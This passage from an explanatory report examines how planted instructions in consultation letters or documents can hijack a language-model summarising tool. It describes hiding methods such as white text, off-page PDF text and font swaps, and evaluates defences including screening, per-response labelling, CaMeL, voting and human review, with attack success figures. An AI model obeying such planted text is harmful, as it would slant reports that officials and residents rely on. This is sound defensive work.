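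Researchers have tested attacks on conclusions, for example in the experiment with consensus statements and in *DRNoise*, but they fixed the attacks in advance. The city would have to run its own test and carefully define what counts as a successful attack, because a report can rank exemptions first without any attack.

Suppose the testers draw 200 random batches of 100 letters and add one planted letter to each. The tool ranks exemptions first in 24 batches, or 12%. They then replace the planted letter with an ordinary one of the same length that makes the same request, and the tool ranks exemptions first in ten batches, or 5%. The effect of the attack is the difference of seven percentage points, with a margin of error of about five, whereas without the comparison the testers would have attributed all 24 cases to the attack.

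To make the test adaptive, the testers could let a skilled colleague read the tool's instructions, practise for a week and choose the letter. The result would apply to an attacker with that much knowledge and time.

### Mathematical guarantees

A measured rate describes the attacks that somebody tried. A mathematical guarantee, or certified bound, covers every attack in a defined set, including those that nobody has thought of. In the notation used earlier for the worst case, with documents D, pipeline f and possible changes T, the guarantee for a count states that for every t in T:

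|f(t(D)) − f(D)| ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest change that any of these attacks can cause.

The city can get a guarantee like this for its counts if it fixes the list of themes in advance, has the model label each letter separately, and uses code to add up the labels. Then 20 planted letters can change any count by at most 20 and any percentage by at most 0.2 points, however the attacker words them.

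Voting can extend the idea to conclusions that a model draws from many letters at once. Suppose software divides the letters into 101 groups, and the model decides separately for each group whether most writers support the closure. It answers yes for 70 groups and no for 31, so the overall answer is yes. Each planted letter enters one group and can change at most one vote. Changing 19 votes would still leave a majority of 51 to 50, so an attacker needs at least 20 planted letters to reverse the result. The assignment of letters to groups can't depend on their order, because one extra letter could then shift thousands of others into new groups. The software can instead assign each letter by, for example, a code calculated from its text.

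Both guarantees hold only for a limited number of planted letters, so they don't cover a campaigner who invents 5,000 residents. They also compare the result with what the same run would have produced without the attack, so they don't cover the model's ordinary variation between runs. If one model reads all the letters together and writes the summary, the design gives no useful bound, because a single letter could in principle change every sentence.

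## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

The city can add safeguards at almost every step of its pipeline. Most address one kind of failure, and several make the tool worse at handling honest letters, so the choice depends on which failures the city most wants to prevent.

### Removing text that a person could not see

The most common way to hide an instruction is to write it in white text on a white background. *PhantomLint* (2025) also describes text placed behind an image or outside the visible part of a PDF page, and *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes fonts that display one character while the file stores another. A filter that looks for white text would miss these other methods, so *PhantomLint* argues that detection should not depend on the hiding method.

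The city could ignore the text stored in a PDF, turn each page into an image and run character recognition on it. The model would then receive roughly what a person sees, but character recognition would introduce errors into text that was readable before. Alternatively, the city could compare the recognised text with the stored text and have staff check only the files where the two differ by more than a few words. Neither method protects against instructions that are visible on the page.

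### Screening for instructions

A screening step checks each document for planted instructions before the main model reads it. Four independent papers implemented this idea between April and July 2026, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, measured what screening and some simpler defences cost. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, messaging, banking and travel tasks while reading material that may contain an attack. These are the results for GPT-4o, which is now an old model:

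| Defence | Normal tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Marking outside text as data | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Filter that rewrites the text | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

The detector stopped most attacks but also halved the number of normal tasks the agent completed. The rewriting filter, a second model that reproduces each text without the suspicious parts, did much better. However, when the researchers disguised their attacks and then refined them against the filter, 30% of them succeeded on the messaging tasks. The detector in the experiment with consensus statements was never tested against attacks of that kind.

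A rewriting filter is also a poor fit for a consultation because it could delete "ignore the bus company's figures" from a resident's letter, and staff might never know. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found no false alarms, but their agents were not reading thousands of letters full of demands. It would be safer to keep every letter as written and use screening to choose which ones staff should read. Repeating the analyst's request after each letter takes little extra computing, but it lets 28% of attacks through, so it needs to be combined with other defences.

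### Official advice on prompt injection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely, but language models don't separate commands from data, so there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection in the same way.

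He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, mainly with ordinary code that limits what the system can do. He also warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and against blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use of a language model. The newest models' low attack success rates don't contradict this advice, because a low rate on known attacks is not a guarantee.

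The article also endorses the rule that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, for as long as it is processing that text. Any resident may add one opinion to the city's consultation, so a model reading a resident's letter should be able to change only the labels of that response.

### Reading each response separately

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the map-reduce pattern, in which a separate model call reads each document and returns a value of a fixed type, such as yes or no, and ordinary code combines the values. In the paper's example, an assistant looks for this month's invoices in a folder. An attacker can write a file that tricks the model into marking it as an invoice, but could get the same result by supplying a real invoice.

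Suppose 50 of the city's 10,000 responses contain planted instructions that always work. If the tool labels each response alone and code counts the labels, the attackers can add at most 50 mentions to a theme or remove at most 50. That is half a percentage point, so a theme at 20% would end up between 19.5% and 20.5%. If a model summarises all the responses together, a single response with a planted instruction may alter the whole summary. Summarising in batches first would not prevent this, because an instruction that ends up in a batch summary can still reach the model that writes the report.

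The half-point limit depends on several conditions:

- Staff approve the list of themes before labelling starts, since a hostile letter could otherwise influence the list.
- Each model call contains one response and no text from any other.
- The model answers yes or no for each theme, and code rejects any other output.
- Every response counts once, however long it is.
- The model that drafts the report sees the approved theme names and the counts, but no letters. Code inserts the quotations afterwards.

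The limit also applies only to shares of all responses. If 50 hostile letters claim to come from care workers and only 350 real care workers respond, the attackers write 12.5% of that group's answers. Two themes fewer than 50 mentions apart could swap ranks. The limit grows with the number of hostile letters.

Separate calls cost more because each one repeats the instructions and the list of themes. If these take up 1,000 tokens, 10,000 calls add ten million tokens to the 2.7 million in the responses. The total is about 4.5 times as large as with batches of 100.

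A larger drawback is that fixed fields lose any information that no field covers. The carer's letter would become "supports the closure: yes, exemptions: yes, buses: yes", with no sign that her support depends on the exemption. The city can add a field for conditional support, but it can't anticipate every nuance. Links between responses are also lost, for example when a resident agrees with the bus company.

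Staff can recover some of this by reading the responses that the model marks as conditional, referring to another response, or raising a concern that isn't on the list. The city could also let a model write free-form summaries to suggest wording and possible themes, as long as every figure and ranking in the report comes from the separate labels.

### Keeping the reader away from tools and private data

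Some systems, such as research agents, need more freedom than this because they have to search the web, open files and perhaps send somebody a report. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed splitting such an agent into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses which tools to use, but never receives outside documents. A quarantined model reads the documents but has no tools.

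CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on this idea. The privileged model turns the request into a short program before the system opens any document. Separate software runs the program, records where each value came from and checks every use of a tool against a set of rules. One rule might forbid sending private data to an address outside the council. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an instruction that reaches the quarantined model can then change only the value that this model returns. Each value keeps the record of its origin, so in an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an address that the quarantined model copied from an email still counts as untrusted when the program is about to send a message to it.

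CaMeL's protection makes agents less useful. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that the original system completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. In a later comparison in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL worked, but it completed only 29 of 97 normal tasks, while the researchers' own system completed 59. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an agent with no defence.

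Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, extended the design to systems in which one agent passes work to others. They found that protecting each agent separately was not quite enough. An agent could paste text from a document into its request to the next agent, which then treated the text as a trusted instruction. Their version, multi-CaMeL, sends requests and document text through separate channels. These are the shares of attacks that worked:

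| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

On a separate set of professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. GPT-5.5 therefore completed fewer tasks in exchange for protection against attacks that it already resisted. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's 0% attack success rate may only mean that the benchmark's attacks are weak, since large tests with adaptive attacks have had some success against every leading model tested.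 The argument for using CaMeL with the newest models therefore depends mostly on attacks stronger than those in this benchmark.

The city would probably lose much less than these agents did. Many of their failures arose because a model had to plan every step before seeing any data. A consultation tool processes every letter the same way, so a programmer can write the plan once.

Separation limits the actions a system can take, but it doesn't ensure that the text it produces is true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. An instruction planted in the calendar can't make the assistant send a second email, but it can completely change what the first one says. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) also notes that the design doesn't necessarily protect against manipulated data. Separation wouldn't stop a planted sentence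 from slanting a summary.

Private data can also leak through a permitted action. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a case in which the quarantined model quotes private notes in a reply, which the program then sends as planned. The system can block such a reply if the notes are tagged as private. The simplest protection for the city is to store names and addresses in a separate file that the model never receives, although some letters will still contain them.

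### Voting across document groups and across models

Voting lets a system draw one conclusion from many documents without letting any single document decide it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which applies this method to answering questions from retrieved passages. A separate model call answers the question from each passage or small group of passages. For a multiple-choice question, the most common answer wins, so a few hostile passages can't overturn a large lead, just as a few planted letters couldn't overturn the vote among 101 groups.

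Free-text answers are harder to combine because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" have to count as the same answer. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and drops the rare ones. The model then answers the question again using only the remaining keywords. With ten usable answers, a keyword has to appear in at least two, so one hostile passage can't add a keyword by itself.

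Xiang and colleagues tested this with ten passages, one of them hostile. On multiple-choice questions, the small model Mistral 7B answered 81% correctly without an attack, and for 71% of questions its answer was guaranteed to be right whatever the hostile passage contained. On questions with short free answers, the figures were 71% and 38%. Answers chosen from a fixed list are much easier to protect, which is another reason for the city to use yes-or-no labels.

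In tests with real attacks, RobustRAG cut the attacks' success rates from as high as 100% to 15% or less. It took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary question answering. It also lowered quality on longer texts, with Mistral's scores for short biographies falling from 78 out of 100 to between 63 and 71. Its guarantee no longer holds once half of the passages are malicious.

A successor, *PRA-RAG* (2026), draws several subsets of three texts from the eight retrieved and combines what they have in common. If the subsets are random, one poisoned text appears in 37.5% of them, so most subsets are clean. With two poisoned texts, 64% of the subsets would contain at least one.

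The city could use voting to protect its list of themes, which the half-point limit doesn't cover. Suppose it splits the responses into 1,000 batches of ten, has the model list the themes in each, and keeps only themes that appear in at least 51 lists. Fifty hostile letters can affect at most 50 batches, so they can't get an invented theme onto the final list. But the rule would also remove wheelchair access if only 20 people mentioned it. A genuine theme would need just over 50 mentions to be kept, and about twice as many if hostile letters made the model leave it out of some lists.

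A person or a model also has to decide that "carer permits" and "exemptions for carers" are the same theme. A model doing this reads text that attackers may have influenced. For a consultation, it seems better for staff to review the rare themes than for a voting rule to discard them.

Voting across models gives no comparable guarantee, because every model receives the same hostile letter. Voting helps when the models have different weaknesses, but a majority vote like CAT's can't correct a mistake that most of its models share. Running three models also costs roughly three times as much as running one.

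### Source links and underlying records

Linking each sentence in the report to the passage behind it makes errors easier to find. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations sometimes made people rely on AI too much. Explanations reduced this over-reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task from scratch. Checking is easy if a link leads to the right paragraph of the bus company's submission rather than to all 60 pages.

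Code can confirm that a response number exists and that the quoted words appear in that response. A count should link to the list of responses it includes, so that staff can read a sample. The cost is mostly in the software, which has to track each passage's position through splitting and labelling. Links don't help staff find points that the report leaves out, and a genuine quotation can still misrepresent the response it comes from.

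A link also shows only that somebody made a claim. If a submission states that the trial closure cut bus use by 30%, staff need the passenger logs to check this. Receiving all the records at once also helped GPT-5.4 resist the false documents in the *DRNoise* tests. Excluding web pages that anyone can edit would keep out some false claims, but also many comments from real residents.

Records take time to obtain, and some claims have none. They can also come from someone with an interest in the outcome. Here the bus company keeps the logs, so the city might want to compare them with its own traffic counts.

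### When human review catches errors

People catch errors most reliably when the evidence is in front of them and the error is plain. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The source table was on the same screen. The researchers had planted errors of several kinds:

| Error | Share of checks that caught it |
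|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that broke a rule about what counts | 31% |

In another case the AI's figure was right, but to recognise this, workers had to know that companies can calculate emissions from electricity in two ways. Only 21% of the workers judged the figure correctly.

Checking a quotation in the city's report is like looking for wrong digits, while deciding whether a letter fits the definition of a theme is more like applying a rule. If the tool misapplied a definition to 300 letters and reviewers caught 31% of the mistakes, 207 would remain. Officials who know the policy should do better than online workers given a short tutorial, but these results suggest that officials need clear definitions at least as much as the source text.

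The design of the review screen also affects how many of the AI's errors people catch. Half of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and they rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong, than the other half. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers nor showing three wrong figures at the start made a clear difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI rejected more correct figures than enthusiasts but also caught more errors, and were more accurate overall. The city should therefore let reviewers reject a label with one click and shouldn't choose only enthusiasts as reviewers.

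Deference is stronger when the right answer is a matter of judgement. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, workers chose 40% of GPT-4's labels by majority when they had not seen them and 81–87% when they had. All five workers agreed with 38% of the labels when these were already highlighted on the screen, and with 8% when they saw no suggestions. Workers passed basic comprehension checks about equally often in every condition, so they had apparently not stopped paying attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of this bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

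Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to experiments summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, but it also takes more of their time. One person would need about 56 hours to check 10,000 labelled responses at 20 seconds each, which is roughly Consult's median review time, and long submissions would add to that. Labelling all 10,000 from scratch would presumably take much longer. The city could have staff label a random sample without seeing the tool's labels, then use the results to decide which themes need a full check.

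Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, so a system that requires approval at every step may be less safe than one that rarely does. People also tend to miss problems that an automated aid has not flagged. If staff read only the letters that the tool flags as difficult, they will never see those it misread with high confidence. They should therefore also check a random sample of the letters it did not flag.
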